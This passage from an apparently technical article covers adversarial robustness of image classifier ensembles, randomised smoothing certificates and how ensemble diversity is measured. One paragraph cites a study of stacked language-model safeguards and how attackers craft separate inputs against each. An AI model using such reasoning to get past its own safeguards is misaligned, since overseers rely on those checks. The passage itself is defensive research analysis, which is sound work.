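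Changing the settings can also trade robustness for ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, putting more weight on unaltered images raised accuracy on those images from 85.74% to 89.14% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.75% to 46.74%.

### Certified gains from randomised smoothing

A mathematical certificate removes the need to guess how good the attack was. Randomised smoothing adds normally distributed noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the classifier chooses that class with probability $p > 1/2$, no perturbation shorter than

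$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the Euclidean norm can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, raising $p$ from 0.7 to 0.9 extends this certified radius from 0.26 to 0.64. In practice, the designer estimates $p$ from samples, so the certificate has a small, stated chance of being wrong.

An ensemble can raise $p$ because averaging its members' scores reduces the effect of the noise. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) tested ensembles of 3 to 10 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*. The ensembles' average certified radius was 5% to 21% larger than their strongest member's, and reached 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet.

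A simple model connects this result to the linear example. Suppose each member's margin varies normally under the noise, with the same mean and spread, and the variations of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Averaging $L$ members then multiplies the certified radius by

$$\sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)\rho}}$$

This is the earlier formula for the perturbation size needed to fool every member, with the correlation in place of the cosine. Ten independent members would more than triple the radius. A gain of 21% from ten members corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65, so separately trained networks respond to noise in much the same way.

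This benefit does not seem to require different training methods. *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023) finds clear gains in accuracy and certified robustness whether or not the members share a training method.

*Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) combines smoothed classifiers as heads on a shared backbone. Sharing the backbone saves computation, which matters because smoothing requires classifying many noisy copies of each image. But because all the heads receive the same disturbed features, they probably also respond more similarly to noise, and this similarity would reduce the gain from averaging.

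Certificates for Euclidean perturbations guarantee little under the usual maximum-norm budget. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 0.86 is about half the length of the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows, so most of those certificates would not cover that budget.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers working on language models have had the same difficulty measuring diversity. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) study systems that stack several safeguards in the hope that one catches what another misses. They point out that when the attacker designs a new input for each of two safeguards, a diversity statistic measures whether the same goals are achievable against both, rather than whether both fail on the same input. Neither quantity predicts the result of an attack on the whole system.

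For image classifiers, three measurements need to be distinguished: whether each member can be fooled on a given image by some perturbation, possibly a different one for each member; whether a single perturbation fools several members; and how often the complete defence fails under a joint attack. The first two are easier to obtain but can be badly misleading.

Suppose two members can each be fooled on the same half of the images, so their vulnerabilities have a correlation of 1. Despite this apparent lack of diversity, random selection keeps 75% accuracy if no single perturbation fools both members, and 50% if one always does.

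Low transfer between the members would not settle which case applies. The evaluator has to estimate $q$, the share of images on which each member can be fooled separately but no single perturbation fools both. Finding a perturbation that fools both members rules an image out of this group, but a failed attack may have missed one. Measured values of $q$ are therefore upper bounds if the attacks on the separate members find every image on which each can be fooled.
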